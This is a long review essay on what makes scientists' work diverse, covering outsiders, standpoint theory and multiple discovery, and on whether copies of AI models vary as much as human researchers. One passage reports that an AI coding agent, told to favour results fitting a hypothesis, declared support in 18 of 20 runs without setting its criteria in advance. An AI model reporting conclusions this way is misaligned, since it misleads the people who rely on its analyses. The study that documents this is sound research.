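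Both scientists presumably knew the relevant facts, that helium atoms don't bind to one another and that helium behaves like other gases. But they had learned what a molecule is by solving different problems, and each judged the new case by its likeness to the old ones. Kuhn called such model solutions paradigms, and later exemplars. He argues that students of mechanics learn what "force" and "mass" mean less from the textbook's definitions than from working through exercises, until a new problem looks like one they have already solved. He adds that most scientists are little better than laypeople at stating the foundations of their own field. In a later chapter, *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, he compares this training to learning to read a contour map, on which a student sees lines and a cartographer sees terrain.

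Kuhn heard the helium story second-hand, and the two scientists could have settled the matter by agreeing on a definition. Training had more serious effects in the discovery of oxygen. In the 1770s, chemists tested the "goodness" of air by mixing it with nitric oxide over water and measuring how much gas remained. Joseph Priestley tried this on oxygen released by heating mercury oxide. With the standard proportions, about as much gas remained as with ordinary air, so he took the oxygen for a kind of air. Much later, and partly by accident, he tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost no gas remained. The standard test had worked well for the gases chemists already knew, but it misled them about oxygen.

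Antoine Lavoisier used the same test and at first made the same mistake, but by 1777 he had concluded that the gas was a distinct substance. Priestley never accepted this. Kuhn argues that Lavoisier was ready to see what Priestley could not because he had suspected for years that burning bodies absorb part of the air. Lavoisier was as well trained in the chemistry of gases as Priestley, so he differed in what he expected, not in being an outsider to the field.

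### Do outsiders solve what insiders cannot?

Someone from another discipline may find a problem easier because they describe it differently. A circle has a simpler equation if you describe points by their distance and direction from its centre than if you use horizontal and vertical coordinates. The reverse is true for a rectangle. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, borrow this example from the social scientist Scott Page. They also mention a physicist who used electromagnetism to solve a chemical engineering problem that had held up a company for a long time.

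Jeppesen and Lakhani studied InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving research problems, most of which their own scientists had failed to solve. Twenty-six companies had posted 166 problems. Of the 14,659 people who opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted a solution, and the companies paid prizes for 49 of the problems. Jeppesen and Lakhani asked the people who submitted solutions how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). They report that among the 320 who gave complete answers, 39 of them winners, each step away from the solver's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.7%. Women were also more likely to win, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women's exclusion from the scientific establishment, but only seven of the 39 winners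 were women.

Outsiders who submit a solution may not be typical of outsiders. A chemist might try any chemistry problem, while a physicist might try one only after recognising something familiar in it. Jeppesen and Lakhani therefore first modelled who submitted a solution after opening a problem, using factors such as the size of the prize and the person's stated interests, and then corrected their estimate of who won. This correction can't remove differences they didn't measure. The problems were also selected, because the companies' own specialists had already failed at most of them, so problems that ordinary expertise could solve were probably rare.

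The sociologist Thomas Gieryn and the historian Richard Hirsh credited outsiders with "a useful ignorance of prevailing assumptions and theories". In the InnoCentive data, outsiders' existing knowledge seems to have mattered at least as much. Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their solution at least partly on one that they or somebody else had already developed. People who listed fewer scientific interests were also somewhat more likely to win, though this result is statistically weak. The typical successful outsider may therefore have been a specialist in another field who already had most of an answer.

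Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, looked for the same effect in 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. They built a model that predicts which keywords, and which cited journals, will appear together in the next year's papers. It gives a combination a high probability if its keywords or journals are widely used and have been close in earlier research. They count a paper as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability.

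Among biomedical papers, those with the most surprising combinations of both keywords and journals were about five times as likely as a random paper to be among the most cited tenth of their year. Shi and Evans also compared three ways a surprising paper might arise. One scientist may have an unusual mixture of experience, a team may include people from different fields, or scientists from one field may publish in a journal of a distant field, which the paper calls an expedition. Expeditions had the strongest link to success. Around 35% of the most distant ones were in the top tenth, 3.5 times the rate for random papers. For patents there was no significant link.

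All these papers had passed peer review, and Shi and Evans acknowledge that they could not see the ones reviewers rejected. If reviewers are stricter with outsiders, the outsiders' published papers could look much better than the insiders' even when the two groups submit equally good work. Suppose each group sends a journal 100 papers, ten of them excellent. If the journal accepts all the insiders' papers but only 20 of the outsiders', including the ten excellent ones, half of the outsiders' published papers will be excellent, compared with a tenth of the insiders'.

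### What happens to people who change fields

Studies that follow people from the moment they try to change fields capture more of the failures. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed all 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different field. The researchers measured the distance between two fields by how much the text of their papers differed.

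Applicants who moved further had slightly lower undergraduate grades. After adjusting for grades and other differences, an average move between fields went with a 5.3% lower chance of admission. Students who had made such a move also graduated more slowly, with a rate of graduating at any given time 10.7% lower than that of students who had stayed in their field. They published about as much as the others, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the top fifth of their year. So these students did not show the pattern of many failures and a few great successes that people often expect from outsiders. However, the study covers only early publications, and only people whom the university had admitted.

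Other research also finds advantages in staying in one research area. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that when biomedical researchers became more specialised by one standard deviation, their papers had 25.7% more impact. An earlier study found that established scientists' work has less impact the further they move from their previous research. A reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) objected that the study had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving, and that the timing of rewards might explain some of the drop in impact. But specialisation can become a handicap when a field changes quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) finds that machine-learning researchers who kept to their earlier directions after deep learning took over in 2013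 published more, but their work had less impact.

Outsiders could be valuable to a field even if they did worse than insiders on average. A company on InnoCentive pays only for a solution that works, so people whose attempts fail get nothing for their time. A failed attempt wouldn't delay a degree for a copy of an AI model, as it might for a student, so a developer that could recognise a good result could have hundreds of copies try methods from other fields on a chemistry problem.

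### Predicting discoveries from where scientists are

If scientists mostly make the discoveries that their training and colleagues prepare them to make, we should be able to predict discoveries from scientists' fields and colleagues, and also find good ideas that no one is in a position to have. In the 1980s, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to thick blood, while another group showed that fish oil thins blood. No scientist was working on both. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and later experiments supported the idea.

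Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, turned this into a general method. To predict which materials scientists will find to have a useful property, their program goes through four steps:

1. It treats each paper as a group made up of its authors and the materials and properties that it mentions.
2. It starts from a property, such as ferroelectricity (an electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse). It picks a random paper that mentions the property, then a random author or material from that paper, then another paper with the same author or material, and so on.
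3. It repeats this many times. A material that often turns up near the property is one that people who study the property could easily think of, because they or their colleagues have worked with it.
4. It ranks the materials by closeness to the property and predicts that scientists will discover the property in the top 50.

The third step removes the authors' names from each walk, then treats what remains as a sentence and runs it through a program designed to learn which words occur near each other.

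Sourati and Evans gave the program papers published before 2001 and checked its predictions against discoveries up to 2018. Its predictions about which of 100,000 compounds had any of three electrical properties were right about twice as often as those of a program that used only the papers' text. Its predictions about which existing drugs might treat any of 100 diseases were right 43% more often. The advantage was largest for Covid-19, where 36% to 38% of the drugs it suggested entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-only program. The method also predicted who would make discoveries. Of the 50 researchers it ranked highest for ferroelectric materials, 40% published such a discovery within a year.

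Only part of this advantage came from using data about people. A version of the program that ignored authors also did much better than the text-only one, probably because it left out vague words that carry little information. The Covid-19 result is good evidence that people's positions influence what they try. It is weaker evidence about whether they choose well, because a clinical trial shows that scientists thought a drug was worth testing, not that it worked.

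To find ideas like Swanson's, Sourati and Evans gave each material two scores. The first measured plausibility, based on how closely the text of the literature connected the material to the property. The second counted the steps between the material and the property in the network of papers and authors. They combined the scores using a setting from −1 to 1. Negative values favoured materials close to the experts, and positive values favoured materials far from them. At zero, distance from the experts had no effect.

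As the setting rose above zero, scientists discovered fewer of the suggested materials and usually took longer to discover them. Most suggestions had never been tested, so Sourati and Evans estimated their promise from physical theory or, for drugs, from maps of how proteins interact. The estimates stayed high until the setting reached about 0.4, and the best range was usually 0.2 to 0.3. In the cases they examined, the suggestions at some settings had a higher average estimate than the discoveries scientists had published. If these estimates are right, scientists were missing good candidates because nobody was in a position to think of them. But the estimates are calculations, and a promising compound can still fail in the laboratory.

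### A model that has read every discipline

A language model has read about Raynaud's disorder and about fish oil. Has it therefore had the training of every discipline, or of none?

An AI model has arguably been trained in every discipline. Most exemplars, the solved problems from which students learn a field, are in textbooks, so they are part of the training that all copies share. Models also practise on problems whose answers a program can check, which is close to the exercises that Kuhn thought essential. A copy could defend either answer to the question of whether a helium atom is a molecule, and explain why someone would give the other. Ten copies could take up ten disciplines as soon as they read their instructions, whereas a person would need years for each. Pooling their knowledge would not remove the differences between them, because every copy already knows what the others know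 and they differ only in where they were told to start.

But a specialist's value may lie partly in what they never learned, or in what they learned first. The chemist thought of gases automatically when asked about helium, while a copy has to choose a discipline's perspective or be given one. Nobody will ask for a physicist's view of a chemistry problem unless they suspect it might help. And if a copy is told to ignore everything chemists have tried, that knowledge is still in its weights and may still affect which ideas seem natural. Only training on restricted data would produce a model that had never learned it.

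There is little evidence that ignorance itself helps, since InnoCentive's winners mostly brought solutions with them and Lavoisier knew the standard test. What comes to mind first seems to matter more, and Artiles, Weiss and colleagues give some evidence on this in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026). They broke 16,068 papers about language models down into 273 recurring ideas, such as a training method or a way of testing a model. They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 the whole list and asked it to pick three ideas that would combine into a new and feasible project. They did this 300 times in separate conversations, reordering the list each time.

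They measured idea diversity with the Vendi score, which here depends on how many ideas the projects share. It is 300 if no two projects have an idea in common and 1 if all the projects are the same.

| How the 300 projects were chosen | Effective number of different projects |
|---|---|
| Claude, separate conversations | 56.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, separate conversations | 97.4 |
| Gemini, one conversation | 182.7 |
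| Claude, one conversation | 197.9 |
| Artiles and colleagues' program | 225.2 |
| At random | 250.4 |

Claude could see every idea, but in separate conversations it kept choosing the same few, many of them about interpreting what happens inside a model. When it chose all 300 projects in one conversation and could see what it had already chosen, its choices covered far more of the field. So the models could choose projects from most of the field, but copies working separately with the same instructions did not spread out over it.

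The program in the table builds on Sourati and Evans's work. Artiles and colleagues trained two small models rather than using random walks, which would not have helped because machine-learning researchers publish so widely that almost any two ideas are within two steps of each other. One model predicted whether three ideas could belong in the same paper, and the other predicted whether any group of existing authors was likely to combine them. The program picked combinations that scored high on the first prediction and low on the second.

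It is hard to say whether these projects are any good. Ten human raters gave the program's projects and Claude's the same average score, 4.03, but they gave randomly chosen combinations 3.75, so the ratings hardly separate good projects from arbitrary ones. The researchers also trained a version on papers from before 2025 and had it pick 10,000 of 1.1 million possible combinations. When it scored combinations only on how well their ideas fit together, its picks included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in papers in 2025, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. The number fell to 31 when avoiding existing authors counted for more than half of the score, and to none when it counted for nine-tenths. This could mean that people couldn't think of these combinations or that the combinations weren't worth pursuing. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells tools for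 finding research ideas.

The method also can't produce an idea that isn't already on its list. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* describes a similar weakness in systems that link pairs of established concepts. These systems favour topics that the literature already mentions often and may miss emerging ones.

Artiles and colleagues also checked whether projects stayed different once work on them began. An automated research system refined ten projects from each source, ran small experiments and wrote reports. Of the ten projects Claude had chosen, two were about interpreting models at the start and eight were by the end. None of the ten from their program moved in that direction. Projects tended to drift into a familiar subject only if they had started close to it. Ten projects from each source is a very small sample, but the directed copies in Wen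 and colleagues' experiment also kept exploring different approaches after starting from different places.

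## How do life history and social position direct research?

Before scientists train in a discipline, their lives have already steered them towards some subjects and away from others. The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent* gives the example of the engineer Linda Griffith, who works on endometriosis, a painful and often misdiagnosed disease that has affected her life. One case could be a coincidence, but two large studies of American patents found similar patterns across many thousands of people.

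### Growing up near inventors

Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked the patent records of 1.2 million inventors to tax returns. They could also identify the parents of people born in the early 1980s. In this group, two of every 1,000 people whose parents were not inventors had applied for or received a patent by 2014, compared with 18 of every 1,000 whose parents were.

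Inventors' children may inherit ability, so this gap alone doesn't show that growing up around inventions matters. Bell and colleagues therefore looked at what the children invented. The patent office sorts inventions into 445 classes, narrow enough to separate amplifiers from antennas. A child might inherit a talent for electronics, but is very unlikely to inherit one specifically for amplifiers. Yet excluding children who shared a patent with their father, nearly 1 in 1,000 inventors' children patented in exactly their father's class, compared with fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 in the most similar other class. From this difference, Bell and colleagues estimate that exposure to a parent's inventing raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by at least 35%.

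People outside the family had a similar influence. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, as were those from Minneapolis, where many companies make medical devices, to patent medical devices. Girls more often became inventors in a field if women invented in it where they grew up, while the number of male inventors there made little difference.

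The study is observational, but it is hard to think of an inherited trait that would produce such specific patterns. It is less clear what the children got from the people around them. A father who designs amplifiers can teach his child about them, make the work look attractive or help the child get a job, and Bell and colleagues count all of these as exposure. But a child who gets a job through a family friend has not necessarily noticed anything that others miss.

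This kind of exposure also passes on existing interests and does not create new ones. It keeps inventors varied because children grow up near different industries. A copy of an AI model has read about all 445 classes, so it doesn't need neighbours to learn about a field. But no copy has a reason of its own to spend years on amplifiers rather than antennas.

Many people who could have become inventors never had this exposure. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-average incomes. Mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap between high- and lower-income children in New York, and almost none of the gap between boys and girls. The women and poorer people who did become inventors had their patents cited about as often as anyone else's. If barriers had kept out only the weaker candidates,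 these inventors' patents should have been cited more often. Bell and colleagues conclude that there are many "lost Einsteins", who would have made important inventions if they had been exposed to inventing as children.

### Who invents for women

Losing these people would reduce the number of inventions, but it would reduce the variety of inventions only if they would have worked on different things from other inventors. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) tested this with all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010, more than 440,000 of them. Patents by all-female teams were 35% more likely to focus on women's health than patents by all-male teams. For teams with a majority of women, AFP reported a figure of 18%.

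*Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019), an earlier draft, describes the method. The researchers inferred inventors' sex from their names, and classified a name only if it belonged to one sex at least 95% of the time. They then ran the opening text of each patent through a program that the US National Library of Medicine uses to label medical writing. One of its labels marks texts about female organs, diseases or bodily processes.

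The 35% is a relative difference. If 10% of all-male teams' patents focused on women's health, the figure for all-female teams would be 13.5%, so most of their patents would still be about something else. An inventor's sex is therefore a weak predictor of what that person will invent, although the difference adds up over hundreds of thousands of patents.

The difference lasted for decades and also appeared within research areas, so it probably doesn't arise only because women work more often in branches of medicine that deal with women's bodies. In the 2019 draft, the difference was larger when women had more control. Teams with at least one woman were 19% more likely to produce a patent focused on women, teams led by a woman 26%, and women inventing alone nearly 40%. This suggests that women choose such topics when they can. But a company might also put women in charge of its women's health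 projects, and patents don't record who chose the topic.

McGill University's *Patently harmful* reports an estimate that there would have been about 6,500 more inventions focused on women if women had patented as much as men. The estimate assumes that the additional female inventors would have chosen topics as the existing ones did. *Patently harmful* also reports that female inventors were more likely than male inventors to check whether a treatment affects men and women differently, so they differed in their methods as well as their topics.

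Koning became interested in the subject through someone else's experience. He told AFP about a frightening diagnosis in his family of postpartum pre-eclampsia, which causes high blood pressure after childbirth. He and his partner were also disappointed by the technology on sale for mothers. A man can therefore ask a question that comes from women's experience, though Koning had to be close to someone who had that experience.

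### Standpoint theory and the coy female

Standpoint theory is an attempt to explain why social position should matter to knowledge. Feminist philosophers and sociologists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s from Karl Marx's idea that workers can see how an economy exploits them, while owners have no need to notice. The philosopher Sandra Harding criticised early versions of the theory and later defended one in which researchers start from the lives of people with little power.

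Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, distinguishes a social location from a standpoint. A location is a person's place in a society's hierarchy. A standpoint is a critical understanding of how that place affects what people know, and it takes work to achieve. Wylie's example is Blanche, a black domestic worker who solves a murder in a crime novel by Barbara Neely. Blanche's white employers talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and her livelihood depends on judging their characters correctly. She therefore has to understand their world as well as her own, while they don't need to understand hers.

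Applied to science, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's social positions affect what they experience.
2. What they experience affects what they notice and ask.
3. Other people can't get all of this from reports.
4. So research loses something when people from some position are absent.

The study of monkeys and apes is often used to show how scientists' lives and social positions direct their research. *Empathy, Polyandry, and the Myth of the Coy Female* (Hrdy, 1986) traces a mistaken view of females in that field to experiments on fruit flies. In 1948 the geneticist Angus Bateman reported 64 breeding experiments in which 21% of males but only 4% of females had no offspring. The most successful male had nearly three times as many offspring as the most successful female. Bateman concluded that a male always gains from mating again, while a female gains little after the first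 time, and he extended this to nearly all animals, including humans. Biologists came to describe females in general as "coy". By the 1960s, observers had seen female baboons and chimpanzees mate with many males, but hardly anyone asked why.

As a graduate student at Harvard in the 1970s, Hrdy studied langurs, a kind of Indian monkey, to find out why males sometimes killed infants. She concluded that males entering a group from outside did so because the mothers would then be ready to mate with them sooner. Hrdy increasingly identified with the mothers, who faced such a male every 27 months on average, and began to wonder what they could do about it. She had often seen females leave their group to approach strange males, and now she asked why they took the risk. One possible answer is that males treat an infant differently if they have mated with its mother, so a female can protect her infants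 by mating with several males.

Hrdy thinks this change happened because women had identified with female animals, just as men had long identified with males. She does not credit better data, because the evidence was already in print. The primatologist Linda Fedigan describes a similar experience in *My path to primatology* (2022). She was teaching an evening course in introductory primatology, with a large section on male-dominated baboon societies, while spending her days with captive vervet monkeys. Female vervets sometimes responded to a male's invitation to mate by turning round and threatening him, even if he was the top male.

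### Do people in the same position see the same things?

One objection is that members of the same group disagree. Hrdy points out that women already working in primatology in the 1960s, including Jane Goodall, also described monkey societies as centred on males. Several men did important early work on relations between females, males and infants. In 1958, Japanese researchers showed that female monkeys inherit their rank through their mothers. Fedigan gives much of the credit for her own interest in females' lives to Japanese colleagues, who taught her to recognise 150 macaques and gave her 18 years of records. Some of what looks like the effect of being a woman may therefore come from a different research tradition.

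Wylie (2012), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, replies that a social category can affect its members' lives without making them alike. This fits the patent data, which show a modest difference in averages and a lot of overlap. But the reply also means that adding one woman to a team, or giving one copy a woman's persona, doesn't add "the female perspective".

The women of the 1960s and those of the 1970s asked different questions, so sex alone cannot explain the difference. Hrdy says that she began to see female langurs differently as she became aware of the power men had over women in her own life. Her account supports Wylie's view that a standpoint requires reflection. Archaeology is a partial exception. Nearly half of those at the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, disavowed any connection with feminism, but researchers in this field still challenged old assumptions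 about men's and women's roles in the past. Wylie suggests that simply being among the first large groups of women in a male profession made some of these researchers doubt those assumptions.

Critics also accuse standpoint theorists of claiming that oppressed people automatically know better. The philosophy blog post *Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (Love of All Wisdom, 2026) accepts that marginalised people may see things differently but finds no reason to think they see them better. If Marx was right about capitalism, Friedrich Engels, the son of a factory owner, understood it better than most workers did. Oppression can also make people's views less accurate, for instance by keeping them from a scientific education.

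Wylie argues that whether people's social position helps them know more depends on the question. She denies that standpoint theorists think disadvantaged people automatically know better. A worker in a Mexican assembly plant may know exactly how managers squeeze more work out of people, but not why investors moved the factory there from West Virginia. This view makes the theory more plausible but less useful for deciding whom to believe, because someone has to check each case.

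A group can gain from members who notice different things even if none of them is more often right, as long as the group tests their claims. Primatologists needed such tests because some accounts replaced the image of the passive female primate with one of a female who behaved like an ambitious professional. The anthropologist Susan Sperling wrote, "Langurs with lipstick are no improvement over baboons with briefcases". Hrdy also worried that her field was exchanging one set of biases for another.

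### Does research need the experience or only the question?

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people have to undergo some experiences to know what they are like. Nobody can learn the taste of durian, a pungent Asian fruit, from a description. Paul thinks that people who have never had a child likewise can't know what it will be like for them. If so, a copy could read every published account of endometriosis and still not know what the pain is like.

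But research may not need this knowledge. Hrdy had no first-hand experience of a langur's life, but she contributed questions about it, such as why a pregnant female would risk leaving her group to mate with strangers. Anyone who reads that question can investigate it, and Hrdy describes "a small stampede by members of both sexes" to study what females were doing. *That's Above My Paygrade* (Tilton, 2024) argues that men can achieve feminist standpoints and white people can achieve black feminist ones, and that denying this gives both groups an excuse for ignorance.

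On this view, someone may need the experience to think of a question, but others can use the question without it. Every copy would then benefit from all the lives people have written about, which are far more than any one scientist could read about. This would make the copies better informed but no more different from each other.

However, researchers don't always take up a question once it has been published. In 1966 the psychiatrist Mary Jane Sherfey asked why female primates had evolved to mate so often. Primatologists ignored or mocked her, partly for her politics and partly because her standards of evidence were poor. Hrdy told ProSocial World (2026) that almost none of her colleagues in biology read her own essay when it came out. If a model had been trained on the scientific literature of 1970, its training data would have contained many references to the coy female and very few to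 Sherfey's question. The model could have explained the question if asked, but it would probably not have raised it unprompted.

Some experiences are also missing from the written record because people have no words for them. Wylie describes how women in the 1970s struggled to name what is now called sexual harassment. Many thought it had happened only to them, and saw the pattern only when they compared their experiences. Before that, even a diligent reader would have found little about it. A copy could interview thousands of people and might notice such a pattern sooner than these women did. But it would have to suspect there was something to ask about, and people would have to be willing to tell it.

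Someone who lives with a disease can also keep noticing new things about it, while a written account contains only what its author thought worth mentioning. If Griffith's symptoms changed unexpectedly tomorrow, she could ask a question that isn't in any text. A copy could come closer by following patients for years, with sensors and regular conversations, but it would depend on the patients to notice and report whatever the sensors missed.

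### Would someone else have made the discovery?

Even if a scientist's life history leads them to a discovery, someone else might have made it soon afterwards. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by two or more people. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that such discoveries become more or less inevitable once a culture has the necessary knowledge.

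The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that discoveries are normally made by more than one scientist independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases in detail. He argued that many discoveries seem to have only one author because the others stopped work when they saw that someone had published first. If Merton is right, most scientists are replaceable, and it matters little whose life led to which question.

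But the discoverers in these cases often had similar backgrounds. Darwin and Wallace were both English naturalists who had collected specimens in the tropics and read Thomas Malthus on population. Their case shows that science could have done without either one of them, but not that it could have done without anyone who had travelled and read as they had. The argument from standpoint is about positions that no scientist occupies, so examples of one person replacing another in much the same position don't refute it.

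A list of multiple discoveries also can't include the discoveries that nobody made. The historian Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. If each person chooses at random and m is the average number of people per apple, the probability that exactly k people reach for a given apple is approximately

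e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here m is 1, so no hand reaches about 368 of the apples, one hand reaches each of another 368, and more than one reaches each of the other 264. Multiple discoveries are common, even though more than a third of the apples remain unpicked.

Now suppose all 1,000 people have the same habits and reach only for the 500 apples on one side. On that side, m is 2.

| Number of people who reach for an apple | Apples, if people reach anywhere | Apples, if everyone reaches to one side |
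|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 568 |
| One | 368 | 135 |
| More than one | 264 | 297 |

If scientists all search in the same places, more of their discoveries are made independently by several people, but they find far less in total. A long list of such multiple discoveries could therefore mean either that discoveries are inevitable or that scientists are too much alike. Copies of one AI model that can see each other's work could avoid duplicating it, but they would still miss discoveries in places where none of them thought to look.

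Simultaneous discovery is also poor evidence of how long a discovery would have taken without a particular person. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them only around 1900. The evidence against the idea of the coy female was in print for more than a decade before biologists paid much attention to it. Such a delay does little harm in research on langurs, but patients may not be able to wait that long for a treatment.

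### A monoculture of knowers

In March 2024, before teams of AI copies did research, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett drew on standpoint theory to warn scientists about AI. Their *Nature* article, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, described two kinds of monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI. In a monoculture of knowers, AI replaces people who would have approached a subject from different positions. AI tools reflect the people who built them and the people whose data they learned from, but Messeri and Crockett feared that scientists would not notice the loss of other standpoints, because they might think of AI as having none.

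This was a warning about a risk, not a measurement, and it concerned tools that human scientists would use. Hao and colleagues found a narrower range of subjects in papers using AI, which is some evidence for a monoculture of knowing. Their finding provides little evidence about a monoculture of knowers, because people wrote those papers and chose their topics.

In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (2025), Crockett and Messeri discuss the use of AI models in place of human participants in experiments. Supporters hope this will let psychologists study kinds of people they rarely manage to recruit, but Crockett and Messeri warn that it could instead make findings seem to apply more widely than they do. There is often little data about these people, so a model has less to go on when it imitates them. Copies of a model acting as researchers would have the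 same difficulty, since the social positions missing from science are often poorly represented in their training data.

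## Given the same task, whose work varies more, people's or an AI model's?

Differences in training, equipment and life history matter to science only if they affect scientists' work. One way to compare people with an AI model is to give both the same task and measure how much the answers vary within each group. In most comparisons people's answers vary more, especially when they are asked for ideas. The main exception is data analysis, where one model's methods were about as varied as people's.

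### Many teams, one dataset

Scientists can get very different results from the same question and the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. One team estimated that dark-skinned players had slightly lower odds of a red card than light-skinned players (0.89 times), and another that they had nearly three times the odds (2.93). Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players.

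In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the scans the same way. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported an effect. In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis* (2022), Breznau and colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

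The researchers' backgrounds explained little of this variation. In the red-card study, neither expertise nor prior beliefs accounted for the differences. Breznau and colleagues catalogued every decision they could identify in the teams' work, but these left more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the data and found that researchers' views on immigration did influence their methods and results, though the effect on results was small. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28% of the estimates from anti-immigration teams were significantly negative, compared with 25% from neutral teams.

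These studies fixed the question and the observations in advance, so they left out the two stages where a scientist's life and equipment probably matter most. The remaining variety seems to come from many small, defensible choices, such as which countries to include or which variables to control for. People don't need different backgrounds to make these choices differently, so copies of a model might vary in them too.

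### Twenty runs of the same model

Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with Breznau's question and data. They ran two AI coding agents, Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (using GPT 5.5), 20 times each. In every run, the agent got the same prompt and had no memory of the other runs. It planned the study, wrote and ran the code, and drew a conclusion without human help. The researchers compared these runs with 20 of the 73 human teams, picked at random.

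To measure how alike two analyses were, they recorded 174 possible decisions. They divided the number of decisions the two analyses shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The result, known as Jaccard similarity, is 1 for identical analyses and 0 for analyses with nothing in common.

| | 20 human teams | Claude Code, 20 runs | Codex, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
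| Median similarity of two analyses | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Immigration significantly reduces support | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| No clear effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Immigration significantly increases support | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

Claude Code's analyses differed from one another about as much as people's did, while Codex's were much more alike. Codex matched the human teams only in the number of analyses per run, although Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that it matched the teams' diversity of methods.

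The figure for Claude Code may also overstate how much its runs varied, because the measure compares single analyses and each run tried about 53 of them. If all 20 runs had tried the same 53, most pairs of analyses would still have differed. The runs do seem to have had a good deal in common. All 20 analysed attitudes to jobs, income differences and housing. Eighteen of the 20 plans included leaving out one country at a time to see whether the result changed, which no human plan mentioned. Half of the runs used the 13 countries of an earlier study and only a tenth included Eastern Europe, compared with a quarter of the human teams in each case. The largest group of identical analyses had 18 members for Claude Code and three for the human teams.

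Claude Code's runs also tended to differ from people's analyses in the same way. In its main analysis, the agent usually included the number of immigrants in a country and the yearly inflow together, which none of the 342 human analyses did. Adding one agent to a group of human analysts would therefore introduce a new method, but adding another 19 would add much less that was new.

The two agents mostly reached the same conclusion as the human teams. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in two runs and Codex in three, while eight of 72 human teams did. But when Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared support in 18 of 20 runs, even though its estimates hardly changed. It did so mainly by not stating beforehand what would count as support. Codex declared support in five runs. A single sentence in a shared prompt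 can therefore lead nearly all copies of a model to the same conclusion, a risk that is smaller for independent human teams.

### When the task is to have an idea

People's lead in variety is clearer when the task leaves the question open. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with the papers that scientists published in 2026. The agents worked in four areas of computer science and could search only papers from 2025 or earlier. Each model wrote its proposals in batches of 300. The models were Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon, none of which was among the strongest of late 2026.

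One of the study's measures, citation matching, shows whether the agents drew on the same literature as people:

1. For each proposal, find the 2026 paper with the most similar list of references, using Jaccard similarity, and average these similarities over all proposals.
2. For each 2026 paper, find the proposal with the most similar references, and average again.
3. Combine the two averages in a way that gives a high score only if both are high (their harmonic mean).

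Without the second step, a batch of proposals could score well by imitating one small corner of the field.

Idea matching compares the content of papers and proposals. A program summarises each one under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. It then finds the five proposals closest to each human paper, and a judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, checks under each heading whether any of the five agrees with the paper. Agreement counts for more under headings where human papers rarely agree with each other. If a fraction p of human papers agree with another human paper under a heading, that heading has a weight of −log₂ p. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers shared a problem with another paper but only 4% shared an approach, so agreeing on the approach counts about two and a half times as much as agreeing on the problem.

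Papers by people don't often match each other either. In the area of machine learning systems, their idea matching score was 13.6%. Averaged over all models and areas, the agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The agents were much better at finding the problems people worked on than at arriving at the same approaches.

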